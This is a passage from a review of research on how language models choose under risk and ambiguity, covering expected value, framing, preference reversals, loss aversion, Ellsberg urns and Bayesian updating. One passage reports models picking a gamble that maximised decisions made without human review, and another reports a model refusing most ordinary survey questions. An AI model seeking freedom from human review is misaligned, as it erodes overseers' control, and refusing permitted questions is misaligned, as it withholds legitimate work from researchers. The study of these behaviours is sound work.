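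The choices of the reasoning models GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro correlated at 0.86 to 1 with the ideal chooser's. The correlations were below 0.5 for GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, which Ge and colleagues call conversational models. People's choices correlated at only 0.14, probably because the researchers chose gambles on which people tend to depart from expected payoff. But the conversational models didn't choose much like people either. The closest match, Claude Haiku 4.5, had a correlation of 0.42 with the human choices.

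Swapping the order of the options barely affected the reasoning models but often changed what the conversational models chose. No attitude to risk can justify such a change, so it is the clearest error in the study. Asking for a one-sentence explanation moved most models closer to the ideal chooser, but asking for a mathematical one often moved the conversational models back. Ge and colleagues suggest that models without training in mathematical reasoning respond to the mathematical request with more words but no better reasoning.

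The results on framing are harder to interpret because the study turns gains into losses, which changes the outcome, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's test describes one outcome in two ways. The study's consistency score is also highest when a choice reverses along with the sign. The ideal chooser scores perfectly, because an 80% chance of $5,000 is better than the sure option as a gain and worse as a loss. So does a person who takes the sure gain but gambles on the loss, which is the classic human pattern. A steadily risk-averse person who takes the sure option both times scores zero on that pair. This may explain why people seemed less sensitive to framing than the conversational models, which surprised Ge and colleagues.

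Three pairs of gambles are also too few to estimate the parameters of prospect theory reliably. The estimated curvature of GPT-5.1's value function is 0.87, which is outside its 95% interval of 1.28 to 1.35. For people, the estimate is 0.87 in one version of the theory and 0.04 in another. The paper advises caution in interpreting the parameters.

Training in mathematical reasoning seems to explain much of the split. Open models with such training consistently fell into the first group and those without it into the second, even within the same family. The effect may be reversible. The conversational version of Olmo-3-7B started from the reasoning version after its first round of fine-tuning, yet its choices were much less consistent.

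Marks and Vollberg found a similar pattern with many more gambles. They had nine models choose between a sure amount and a 50:50 gamble, with gains and losses of £0.20 to £12. Kimi K2.5, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano followed expected value closely, accepting at least 94% of the gambles worth more than the sure amount and at most 10% of those worth less. GPT-4o mini accepted 54% of the gambles worth less than the sure amount. Estimates of loss aversion (λ) ranged from 0.88 to 1.59, so all nine models were less loss averse than people usually are.

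*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) estimated λ, the loss-aversion parameter, at about 1 for the Qwen3 versions that reason before answering. For several models that don't reason first, the estimates implied that larger losses made a bet more attractive. The paper interprets this as a sign that those models misunderstood the task, not that they preferred losses.

Reasoning models may have an advantage only on problems that require a calculation. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested seven models on 30 short management scenarios, each with a neutral version and one designed to trigger a bias, such as a loss frame or an irrelevant number. The models answered on a scale, and no calculation gave the right answer. Reasoning models were no less biased than comparable models without reasoning, and using more reasoning tokens didn't reliably reduce the bias. GPT-5.1, which matched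 the ideal chooser almost perfectly in Ge's experiment, shifted its answers by about 30% of the scale on average. When the framing changed, the models moved in the opposite direction from people. The study is weak evidence about models that reason at length, because it has only five scenarios for each bias and GPT-5.1 used fewer than 120 reasoning tokens per answer on average.

### How cautious recent models are

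In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) measured newer models' certainty equivalents for a 50% chance of 20 tokens in a game. These rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6. In this test, 9.5 counts as risk neutral, because a model that prefers the gamble to a sure 9 tokens but takes a sure 10, which equals the gamble's expected value, has its switching point placed midway between 9 and 10.

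GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 gave almost the same answers however the researchers worded the question. Claude Opus 5 was much less stable, and its certainty equivalent moved by about 1.5 tokens depending on whether the offers came together or one at a time. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but its figures measure variation and point the other way.)

The researchers then used dollars and raised the stakes. Each gamble had an equal chance of paying 0.5 or 1.5 times its expected value. The table shows approximate risk premiums.

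| Model | Gamble worth $10 on average | Gamble worth $10 million on average |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Llama 4 Maverick | near 0% | near 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |

Caution that grows with the stakes is not necessarily a bias. A person with $100,000 who values money by its logarithm, a common assumption in economics, would want a risk premium of about 13% on the largest gamble and almost none on the smallest. The 5% premium on a $10 gamble is harder to defend, since under the same assumption it would suit someone whose wealth was about $15. Either way, testing these models with small sums would give a misleading idea of how they would handle large ones.

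Some models also became more cautious when choosing for a person. Kimi K3's certainty equivalent fell from 9.60 tokens when it chose for itself to 7.76 when it chose for a human, and Opus 5's fell from 9.10 to 7.98. GPT-5.6 Sol's stayed at 9.50. Most people are risk averse, so it is reasonable to guess that they would want more cautious choices.

A model can also maximise an expected number without choosing well. One scenario offered an AI system a choice between a guaranteed number of decisions per 100 that it could make without human review and an even chance of 80 or 10. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash calculated that the gamble averages 45 and took it over a guaranteed 34, though nothing in the prompt made autonomy a goal. Opus 5 took a guaranteed 14 over the gamble, writing that it didn't value independent decisions for their own sake. It was strongly risk averse in 6 of the 13 realistic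 scenarios, while most other models were nearly risk neutral in almost all of them. Its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the main analysis. On the autonomy question, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option came first.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found risk aversion in all twelve models they tested. The models chose between investments with stated average returns and standard deviations, and had to answer in a single token, so they could not write out calculations. They ranked the investments consistently, but moving an option to another position or adding a plainly worse third option changed how strongly they preferred one over another. These changes matter most when two options are nearly equal.

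The different answer formats may explain part of the gap between the two studies. Mikaelson and colleagues found that earlier GPT models were closer to risk neutral when they could write out their reasoning or see all the offers together. Some of the models' apparent risk aversion may therefore come from failing to calculate expected values correctly.

Mikaelson and colleagues used two other models to classify the written reasoning behind 13,538 choices that went against expected value. Most of the models stated an expected value in at least 93% of these cases and rarely miscalculated it. Older models in particular often calculated it correctly but then chose against it because of details in the story. Newer models engaged less with the story and followed the expected value. The written reasoning may not be what determined a model's choice, but the pattern resembles the one in RiskEval, where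 models kept answering even when their own stated confidence was too low to justify it.

### Odds inferred from past outcomes

Epistemic uncertainty arises when the chooser has to work out the odds. Ge and colleagues also presented each gamble as a list of 20 or 100 past payoffs, such as $100s and $0s, without stating the probabilities. They call the resulting change in behaviour the description-history gap.

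All the leading models moved away from the ideal chooser and toward the human choices. The change was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and very large for the conversational models. Open reasoning models, which had done well with stated odds, also shifted a lot in most cases. People instead came closer to maximising expected payoff. Many models did better with 100 payoffs than with 20.

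Part of this gap comes from chance in the draws rather than error, since a chooser who follows the observed averages perfectly will often disagree with one who knows the true odds. In the second pair, an 80% chance of $5,000 has a higher expected value than a sure $3,500, but the gamble's observed average is above $3,500 in only about 80% of runs of 20 draws. With 100 draws, this rises to about 99%. In the first pair, where the expected values differ by only 36 cents, the observed averages favour the better option about 54% of the time with 20 draws and 53% with 100.

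This can't explain why the conversational models changed so much more than GPT-5.1, since both groups saw the same kind of histories. But a list of payoffs also requires harder arithmetic than a stated probability, because the model has to count before it can multiply. The gap therefore reflects both missing knowledge and extra calculation. A prompt that gave the totals, such as "$5,000 in 15 of 20 trials", would keep the uncertainty about the odds and remove the counting.

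### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

Even when the odds are stated, a model's preferences can depend on how a researcher asks about them. In the classic human experiments, subjects compare a gamble with a high chance of a moderate prize to one with a low chance of a large prize. Many choose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern economists call preference reversal.

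A model can lose money if it chooses one gamble over another but puts a higher price on the one it rejected. Suppose it chooses the safer gamble over the riskier one but values the safer one at $7 and the riskier one at $9. If it trades at those prices, a dealer can sell it the riskier gamble for $9, swap that for the safer one, and buy the safer one back for $7. The model ends up $2 poorer and holds neither gamble.

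A preregistered experiment in 2026 tested for such reversals in Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5. It used 28 pairs of gambles, plus eight pairs in which one gamble was better in every respect. In separate sessions, the models chose between the gambles in each pair, gave a selling price for the safer one, and gave a selling price for the riskier one. With three prompt formats, two reasoning settings and ten repetitions, this came to 25,920 calls.

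Let c be the share of sessions in which a model chooses the safer gamble, and q the probability that it gives that gamble the higher price, with ties split evenly. The inconsistency rate is

c(1 − q) + (1 − c)q

If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time but prices it higher only 35% of the time, and its choices and prices are independent, they disagree 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 59% of the time. The table gives the averages for the main prompt format.

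| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |

All four models were more consistent at the highest setting, but none was close to fully consistent. They were rarely inconsistent when one gamble was better in both probability and prize, so they could compare gambles that required no trade-off between the two.

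Psychologists would expect this lopsided pattern if asking for a price draws attention to the dollar amounts and asking for a choice draws attention to the odds. But random error could also produce it if prices are noisier than choices. Suppose a model truly prefers the safer gamble and chooses it 95% of the time, but its prices are so erratic that it values that gamble more highly only 60% of the time. It would then show the classic reversal 38% of the time and the opposite reversal 3% of the time. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) examines the same problem in human experiments, where researchers also compare the rates of the two kinds of reversal.

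The experiment's write-up opens with a business deciding which sales lead to call first. One has an 80% chance of a $300 job and the other a 20% chance of a $1,400 job. The write-up gives the two equal expected values, but the correct figures are $240 and $280. A model that recommends calling the first lead but prices the second higher is inconsistent, and only its prices rank the leads by expected value. If the business can call only one lead and cares only about average income, the recommendation costs it $40 in expected income.

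### Biases copied from people

Bini and colleagues tested twelve models from 2023 and 2024 on questions that psychologists had used to document human biases. Six questions concerned preferences, including the framing and lottery questions above, and ten concerned beliefs, such as whether a subject accounts for sample size. Larger and newer models were more rational on belief questions but more human-like on preference questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions correctly, compared with two for Gemini 1.0 Pro. Claude 3 Opus gave human-like answers to four of the six preference questions, compared with one for Claude 2.

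Those models are now outdated, and the trend on preferences doesn't seem to have continued, because most of the newer models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested choose roughly by expected value. The distinction between the two kinds of error is still useful. A model makes an error of belief when it gets a probability wrong, and an error of preference when it misuses a probability that the question supplies. Better knowledge would not fix the second kind.

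Bini and colleagues suspected that training on human feedback made the models' preferences more human. Evidence from small open models points to pretraining instead. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, then measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data. Random variation between training runs had a smaller effect.

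If biases come largely from text about people, a description of biased people might be enough to trigger them. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested this by offering GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B coin tosses that won $6 on one side and lost between $2 and $10 on the other. With no further text, GPT-4o was almost neutral toward losses, with an average λ of 1.09. Its λ was 1.79 after it read the abstract of a meta-analysis that reported strong loss aversion in people, and 1.04 after an abstract that reported almost none. Qwen's λ differed much less, at 1.17 after the first abstract and 1.05 after the second.

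The first abstract describes loss aversion as a bias, so the model adopted behaviour that the text presented as a mistake. However, the prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which offered little basis for a choice except the reported human behaviour. Some of the effect may therefore come from following that instruction.

Another of their experiments avoids that problem. The model was given a description of how people had responded to the same kind of coin tosses and then made its own decisions. Qwen's λ was 1.74 after a description of loss-averse people and about 0.93 after a description of people who favoured gains. GPT-4o's shift was smaller, from about 1.07 to 1.24. Whether the described experiment had 43 or 10,583 participants made no significant difference, although the smaller sample is much weaker evidence of how people behave.

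The models even inferred preferences from choices that revealed none. The prompt described two currencies of equal value and reported that people had preferred 28 units of one to 26 of the other, a choice explained by the larger amount alone. Both models then tended to favour the currency that people had chosen, though less so when this meant giving up half the expected payoff.

These experiments changed the prompt, not the training data, so they show that the two models readily copy behaviour described in the prompt but not that their existing biases arose this way. The copying was weaker in a follow-up in which GPT-4o answered for all the coin tosses at once. There, the description affected its choices only where the gain and the loss were equal, so copying people did not lower its expected winnings.

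## Choices when the odds are unknown

In the bets described so far, a model could read the odds in the prompt or estimate them from a list of past payoffs. Ellsberg's choices withhold the odds of one option, so they are a natural test for ambiguity aversion in language models. Most models tested avoid the urn with unknown odds almost every time. This does not establish that models distinguish missing knowledge from chance, because the prompt identifies the missing odds and a model can respond to that without detecting anything about its own knowledge.

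### A near-total preference for the known urn

*Sparks of Rationality* tested Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B on a choice between two urns of 50 balls. One held 25 red and 25 black balls, and the prompt did not give the mix in the other. In a typical prompt, drawing red from either urn won $30 and drawing black won nothing. The study varied the prize, the wording and the order of the options, and measured how often each model chose the urn with the known mix.

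Most of the language models chose the option with known odds nearly every time, a preference the paper describes as far stronger than the typical human one. By comparison, in the analysis by Dembo and colleagues, a decision model that allows for ambiguity aversion better explained the choices of fewer than half of the human subjects.

The conversational version of Olmo3-7B seemed neutral between the urns, but it was choosing largely by position. Because the options appeared in random order, it picked the known urn about half the time, as it would have if it were indifferent.

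A share near 100% shows that a preference is consistent but doesn't show how strong it is. The models always output their most probable token, so even a slight preference for the known urn would produce that choice in every trial. Halevy avoided this problem by asking people for prices. With models, a researcher could raise the prize on the unknown urn until the model switches. If the known urn pays $30, a model that is indifferent and only breaks ties toward the known urn would switch at $31. A model that follows the maxmin rule and considers any mix from 30% to 70% red plausible would keep choosing the known urn until the other prize reached $50, because 0.3 × 50 equals 0.5 × 30.

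A model could well value the two urns equally here. In the same study, Qwen3-4B followed expected value closely when it knew the odds, and both urns are worth $15 to an expected-value maximiser who thinks every mix equally likely. Also, only red pays in the sample prompt, so a model that put the chance of red in the unknown urn at 49% would choose the known urn every time without violating Savage's axioms.

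The researchers also tested whether sadness changes the preference, since experiments have linked sadness to weaker ambiguity aversion in people. Telling Qwen3-4B to act sad slightly strengthened its preference for the known urn, while adding a "sadness" direction to its activations weakened that preference, mostly at high stakes. The second effect is more human-like but hard to interpret. When a model initially chooses the known urn nearly 100% of the time, anything that disrupts it moves its choices toward 50%, and at least one heavily steered model in the study wrote circular reasoning about what the question was.

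### Betting on both colours

A preference for the known urn conflicts with expected utility only if it persists when the winning colour changes. *Behavioral Economics of AI* tested this with a prompt describing one urn with 50 red and 50 black balls and another with 100 balls in an unknown mix. The model chose an urn for a $20 prize for drawing red, then for a $20 prize for drawing black. The paper counted choosing the known urn both times as the human-like answer.

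GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B each gave that answer in all 100 calls. The table compares this with their share of human-like answers to the study's other preference questions.

| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known or unknown urn, for each colour | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sure amount or gamble, described as gains and then as losses | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
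| Even bet to win $110 or lose $100 | 0% | 66% | 88% | 0% |
| Gains and losses of $5,000 at odds of 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Driving to save $5 on a cheap or an expensive item | 81% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| $100 now or $110 a day later, today or in a month | 0% | 100% | 100% | 93% |

The urn question is the only one on which all four models always matched people. Current models may behave differently from these older ones.

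The design can't rule out that the model was indifferent between the urns. It had to name one, and the known urn was listed first both times. On the framing question, none of the four models consistently picked the first option, so a habit of doing so can't explain all their answers, but position could still decide the answer when a model is indifferent. The model also gave both answers in one response, so it may have chosen the known urn for black partly because it had just chosen it for red.

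A small bonus for the unknown urn would remove the ties. If the unknown urn paid $21 and the known urn $20, a risk-neutral model that chose the known urn for both colours would have to believe the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn was both below about 48% and above about 52%. No probability can be both, so choosing the known urn twice would be clear evidence against expected utility.

### Putting a number on "likely"

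Outside the laboratory, people usually describe uncertain odds in vague words. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Prospect Theory Fails for LLMs*, measured how models bet when the odds are given in such words. They first gave each model 35 pairs of lotteries with numerical odds, repeating each pair 256 times, and fitted the parameters of prospect theory to its choices. They then estimated the probability each model attached to 14 expressions such as "likely", "possible" and "doubtful". Finally, they replaced the numerical odds with words and refitted the parameters.

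To find the probability a model assigns to a word such as "likely", Wang and colleagues had it choose between a stated percentage chance of winning $100 and a $100 prize it was "likely" to win. They varied the stated chance from 5% to 95% in steps of 10 points. The word's probability is the stated chance at which the model picks each option half the time. For example, if a model picks a 55% chance in 40% of samples and a 65% chance in 60% of samples, interpolation puts the word at 60%. The table gives the results, with human estimates from an earlier study.

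| | Almost certain | Highly likely | Likely | Possible | Unlikely | Highly unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 95% | 90% | 80% | 60% | 25% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 56% | 42% | 36% | 33% | 33% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 68% | 58% | 52% | 38% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% | 67% | 5% | 5% | 20% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 92% | 55% | 42% | 38% | 19% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 98% | 95% | 65% | 55% | 3% | 3% |
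| GPT-5-mini | 98% | 71% | 50% | 4% | 3% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 61% | 46% | 4% | 3% | 3% |

The models broadly rank the probability words in a stable order, as the researchers report, but Qwen2.5-7B valued "unlikely" four times as highly as "likely". In an earlier version with longer phrases, the same model preferred a 15% chance of $100 to a prize it was "extremely certain" to win.

GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly preferred a 5% chance of $100 to a "possible" $100. The lowest stated chance was 5%, so a value of 3% means that the model usually chose the 5% chance over the chance described by the word. Both models may treat "possible" as a very small probability, or they may discount a prize because its odds are vague.

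The values for a "highly likely" event and its "highly unlikely" opposite should add up to roughly 100%, as the human estimates do. The sum is lower for all seven models, ranging from 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 98% for Qwen2.5-32B. For "likely" and "unlikely", the human estimates add up to 105%, compared with between 25% and 96% for the models. Ambiguity aversion would produce this shortfall. If "highly likely" means anything from 80% to 95%, and "highly unlikely" anything from 5% to 20%, a chooser who assumes the worst each time values them at 80% and 5%, a total of 85%.

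The shortfall could also come from a habit of picking one label, because the stated chance was always option K and came first. But GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-32B didn't always favour K, since both apparently chose "almost certain" over a stated 95% in every sample. Repeating the test with the labels swapped could distinguish the two explanations.

The table below shows how the fitted parameters changed when words replaced the numbers in both lotteries of each pair. Loss aversion values of 0.01 and 4.00 are the limits of the range the fit allowed.

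| Model | Loss aversion (λ), numbers | Loss aversion (λ), words | Probability weighting (γ), numbers | Probability weighting (γ), words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.75 | 1.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 1.33 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.01 | 4.00 | 3.65 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.91 | 2.53 | 0.90 | 1.74 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.21 | 1.82 | 0.87 | 0.66 |

For three models, γ rose from below 1 to above 1, so they went from overweighting small probabilities to underweighting them. The curvature parameter, which measures how quickly extra money loses value, changed less. Wang and colleagues conclude that models change their choices when a prompt expresses the same uncertainty differently.

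The words did not always match the odds they replaced. For Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers replaced odds of 10% and 90% with "somewhat likely" and "almost certain". By the model's own values, these phrases mean 46% and 98%, which become 32% and 68% when rescaled to add up to 100%. A gamble with a 32% chance of the large prize is much more attractive than one with a 10% chance, so the model should choose differently. The words matched the numbers closely for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B. But prospect theory explained almost none of Qwen2.5-7B's choices with words, and it fitted Qwen2.5-14B's choices poorly even with numbers.

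The word values are therefore better evidence than the changes in the fitted parameters. Both come from quick answers, because the researchers told the open models not to reason and told GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to calculate expected values.

### Questions whose odds nobody can know

An urn with unknown contents still has a definite mix, which repeated draws would reveal. In *Free Energy Heuristics*, Bogdan (2026) assembled 79 questions for which no such procedure exists. They cover forecasts of events that don't recur, invented scenarios, open-ended dilemmas, and strategic situations. One example is a hospital with a single ventilator and two patients with identical clinical profiles, a 35-year-old single parent and a 65-year-old senior physician. Another 50 questions, some about ordinary chance, serve as controls.

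Bogdan predicted that longer reasoning would make answers to the unknowable questions worse but would not harm answers to the controls, which had definite answers. The preregistered experiment tested seven models on 45 items at five reasoning lengths: no reasoning, about 3, 7 and 15 steps, and no limit. Five repetitions of each combination gave 7,875 responses. Longer reasoning lowered accuracy on the unknowable questions by an estimated 17.3 points (95% credible interval 7.7 to 25.5). The controls showed no such loss.

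The five open models had 3 to 32 billion parameters, and the effect was clear in the more capable ones. The two frontier models only tended in the same direction, and the effect was absent or reversed in the two weakest models. The experiment therefore gives little reason to limit reasoning in the best current models.

There is no fact about who should get the ventilator, so "accuracy" on such a question can only measure agreement with a standard that the test's designer chose. A long answer that hedges between two defensible positions could lose points under a standard that rewards choosing one, even if hedging is sensible.

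Bogdan argues that a reasoner that doesn't know how reliable its own beliefs are should stop reasoning early. Each step teaches it something about the question but also commits it more firmly to a view of its own reliability, which carries a penalty in the theory. Bogdan proved that the best number of steps is finite if the reasoner gives enough weight to extreme possibilities about its reliability.

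If each clue also outweighs all the weaker ones combined, as with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, stopping early gives the same choices as a simple heuristic that decides by the best available clue. In that case, though, the remaining clues couldn't reverse the choice, so reading them would do no harm. The condition therefore links the theory to the heuristic but doesn't explain a drop in accuracy.

The theory doesn't explain ambiguity aversion either. Bogdan simulated 200 decision problems and found no robust match between how the early-stopping agent and an ambiguity-averse agent ranked the options.

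The paper also proposes identifying unknowable questions from a model's behaviour. The method combines how much answers vary across five rewordings of a question, how much they vary across ten samples, and the gap between confidence and accuracy. Like semantic entropy, variation across samples is high for a fair coin toss. In the main experiment, questions were classed as unknowable by category, so the models didn't have to recognise them.

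### Fitting urn choices to expected utility

Having a model choose among urns with unknown mixes is not by itself a test of ambiguity aversion. *From Insurance to Urns* (Helzner, 2026) describes a study with 30 urn gambles that pay $0 to $3. Eight give the count of every colour, twelve give limits such as "at least 15 are black", and ten give the count of only one colour. Two models each answered 100 choice problems. Each problem appeared in three different orders and at five settings of the temperature, which controls how random the model's sampling is, for a total of 1,500 choices per model.

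The study measures how closely the choices follow expected utility. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, names the models as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and defines the measure. If the options have expected utilities U₁, U₂ and so on, the probability of choosing option i is

e^(αUᵢ) / Σ e^(αUⱼ)

At a sensitivity of α = 0, the model chooses at random, and as α grows it almost always chooses the best option. With two options worth 0.6 and 0.4, it chooses the better one 50% of the time at α = 0, 73% at α = 5 and 98% at α = 20. Helzner tested whether temperature affects α on the urns and on a task about insurance claims, and found an effect in two of the four combinations of model and task.

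Helzner's analysis cannot test for ambiguity aversion, as Helzner says, because the formula assigns one probability to every outcome, including those with unknown odds. Suppose a model follows the maxmin rule and always takes the known urn, whichever colour wins. If the fit gives red and black equal probability in both urns, the options tie, and the formula predicts a 50:50 choice at every value of α. Lowering the probability of red in the unknown urn fits the bets on red better but the bets on black worse. The estimate may then settle on a low α, which would make a consistent ambiguity-averse model look careless. The analysis also pools all 30 gambles, so it doesn't show whether α differs between known and unknown odds.

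Helzner also brings in the philosopher Isaac Levi, who thought that people who choose the known urn may have no complete ranking of the bets. On this view, the bettor neither prefers the known urn nor finds the two equally good, but has to pick one anyway. In the bonus test described above, someone who was exactly indifferent would switch for an extra dollar, but someone who couldn't rank the bets might still be unable to rank them after the extra dollar. So a model that keeps choosing the known urn at $21 need not be following the maxmin rule.

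### Announced and undetected ambiguity

In every test so far, a person had already identified where knowledge was missing. The urn prompts state that a mix is unknown, Wang and colleagues replaced the numbers with words, and Bogdan sorted the questions into categories. A model can behave like an ambiguity-averse person in an urn test just by associating "unknown" with "avoid".

The model could easily have learned this preference from text. Ellsberg's urns are a famous problem in the study of decisions, and accounts of them usually report that most people prefer the known urn. Experiments by Yechiam and Tarabeih showed that models readily copy human behaviour described in a prompt, and training text might have a similar effect. The near-total preference fits this explanation, because a model that repeated the textbook summary would always choose the known urn, while one that imitated a random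 person would sometimes choose the unknown urn. But breaking ties toward the known urn could produce the same result, so these experiments don't show which explanation is right.

In ordinary use, nobody tells a model that the odds are unknown. Suppose a user asks who will win a match between two teams in an obscure league, and the model knows nothing about either team. It may give each a 50% chance, and do the same for two famous teams that it knows to be evenly matched. If it would bet the same amount on both matches and look nothing up for either, it has not detected the ambiguity about the obscure match. A model could fail in this way and still choose the urn with known odds in all 100 trials of an urn experiment.

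### Tests that would separate the explanations

Researchers can start with the urns, because a few changes to the bets separate explanations that make the same predictions in the standard version. Suppose again that both urns hold 100 balls, and that a winning bet pays $20 on the known urn and $21 on the unknown urn. The table gives the predictions for three risk-neutral choosers.

| Test | Uses one probability for each colour | Maxmin, red between 30% and 70% | Avoids whatever the prompt calls unknown |
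|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on red, then on black | Unknown urn at least once | Known urn both times | Known urn both times |
| Bet that two draws, with the first ball put back, match in colour | Unknown urn | Unknown urn | Known urn |

The bet on matching colours is the one Jabarian and Lazarus gave to people. In this bet the unknown urn is never worse, so the extra dollar makes it the better choice under both decision rules. A model that still picks the known urn is probably reacting to the description rather than the odds. If a model picks the unknown urn here but the known urn for both single colours, its choices fit the maxmin rule.

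Asking a model for the probability of drawing two reds in a row separates its beliefs from its preferences. The probability should be higher for the unknown urn than for the known one. A model that answers 25% for both is treating the unknown urn as if it were certain to be half red. A model that gives the unknown urn a higher probability and still refuses the bet on matching colours can work out the effect of the unknown mix but doesn't use it in its choice.

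The same understanding can be tested by asking how much a model would pay to see one ball, which is then put back, before choosing a colour for a $20 prize. The look is worth nothing for the known urn and about $3.40 for the unknown one, if every mix is equally likely. A maxmin chooser who considers 30% to 70% red plausible would pay up to $4 for a look at the unknown urn, because betting on the colour seen raises the worst-case expected winnings from $6 to $10. A model that would pay the same for both looks has missed the difference between the urns, even if it avoids the unknown one.

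A strong reasoning model could calculate all these answers or remember them from the literature on Ellsberg. Rewording the problems would make recall less likely, for example by describing a crate of two kinds of bolt, only some of which an inspector has counted. But the prompt would still state what is unknown, so a good score would show only that the model can reason about ambiguity when told of it.

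Testing whether a model's choices respond to ambiguity requires questions that expose gaps in the model's own knowledge. A researcher can use pairs of rivers whose lengths the model compares with about 50% confidence. In one session, the model chooses between $20 if a fair coin lands heads and $21 if the first river is longer. In a separate session, it chooses between the same coin bet and $21 if the second river is longer. Choosing the coin both times is Ellsberg's pattern applied to the model's own knowledge. The test also needs pairs that the model compares with high confidence, such as the Nile and the Thames, because a model that simply favors coin bets would choose the coin there too.

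The researcher could then add a line to half of the prompts saying that the model has no information about the rivers. If the model switches to the coin only when the prompt includes that line, it is responding to the line. If it chooses the coin without the line, and mainly on the pairs it can't answer reliably, it is responding to something about its own knowledge. A model could notice its ignorance but be neutral toward it, as expected utility allows. The result would then be negative, and an offer to look up the answer would be a better test.

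None of the experiments in this section made that comparison. A model could not easily pass such a test by recalling accounts of Ellsberg's urns, because no text records which rivers that model knows nothing about.

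## Learning from evidence and seeking more

A model may give each side a 50% chance both in a match between two obscure teams and in one between two famous, evenly matched teams, but it should respond differently to new evidence about them. If it learns that one side in each match won its last three games, its estimate should move a lot for the obscure teams and only a little for the famous ones. It should also pay more for a scouting report on the obscure match. Training on long documents can teach a model to update its estimates this way. Researchers have mostly tested updating beliefs and seeking evidence in separate experiments.

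### Bayes' rule and the martingale test

Bayes' rule determines how far evidence should move a belief. The probability of a hypothesis given the evidence is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. For the unknown urn, each possible share r of red balls is a hypothesis, and all of them start out equally probable. Since a red ball has probability r, drawing one makes an urn that is 80% red four times as probable as an urn that is 20% red. Averaging r under the updated probabilities gives a 2/3 chance that the next ball is red. The known urn allows only one hypothesis, that half its balls are red, so the chance stays at 50%.

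A learner that follows Bayes' rule expects new evidence to leave its belief unchanged on average. Before the first draw from the unknown urn, its estimate for red is 1/2. A red ball would raise it to 2/3 and a black ball would lower it to 1/3, and these average to 1/2. After a red ball, a second red would raise the estimate from 2/3 to 3/4 and a black would lower it to 1/2, for an average of 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Mathematicians call a process like this a martingale. If a model's belief tends to drift from 50% to 60% as it sees more evidence, its estimate should have been 60% at the start.

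The martingale test detects inconsistency, but not whether an update is the right size. A model that always gives 50% passes, even for the unknown urn. A model that raises its probability of red to 90% after one red ball can also pass, if its prior puts nearly all its weight on urns that are close to a single colour.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) applied the test to language models on artificial sequences of yes-or-no outcomes and random numbers. The models failed, and the researchers concluded that language models can't be regarded as Bayesian in general. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied the same test to ordinary multiple-choice questions. The researchers had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same question repeatedly and recorded how its probabilities changed as its answers accumulated. The average probabilities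 drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

Placing five independently sampled answers before the sequence removed most of the drift. It also raised accuracy on a set of common-sense questions from 50% to 78%, matching that of a single direct answer. Fine-tuning the model so that its early predictions matched its later ones reduced the drift too. But stable beliefs weren't always better calibrated. Calibration error with the five sampled answers was 13 points on one benchmark, down from 25 with direct answers, and 20 points on another, up from 11.

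A model that passes the test could reveal its second-order uncertainty. Suppose a learner predicts a ball's colour, samples a ball from its own prediction, treats that ball as a real draw and repeats this many times. The share of red settles at 50% in every run for the known urn, but at a different value in each run for the unknown urn, with the values spread evenly between 0% and 100%. Kim and colleagues scored accuracy and calibration using the average of such end points, so those scores don't show whether the spread distinguishes ignorance from chance.

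### How far beliefs move

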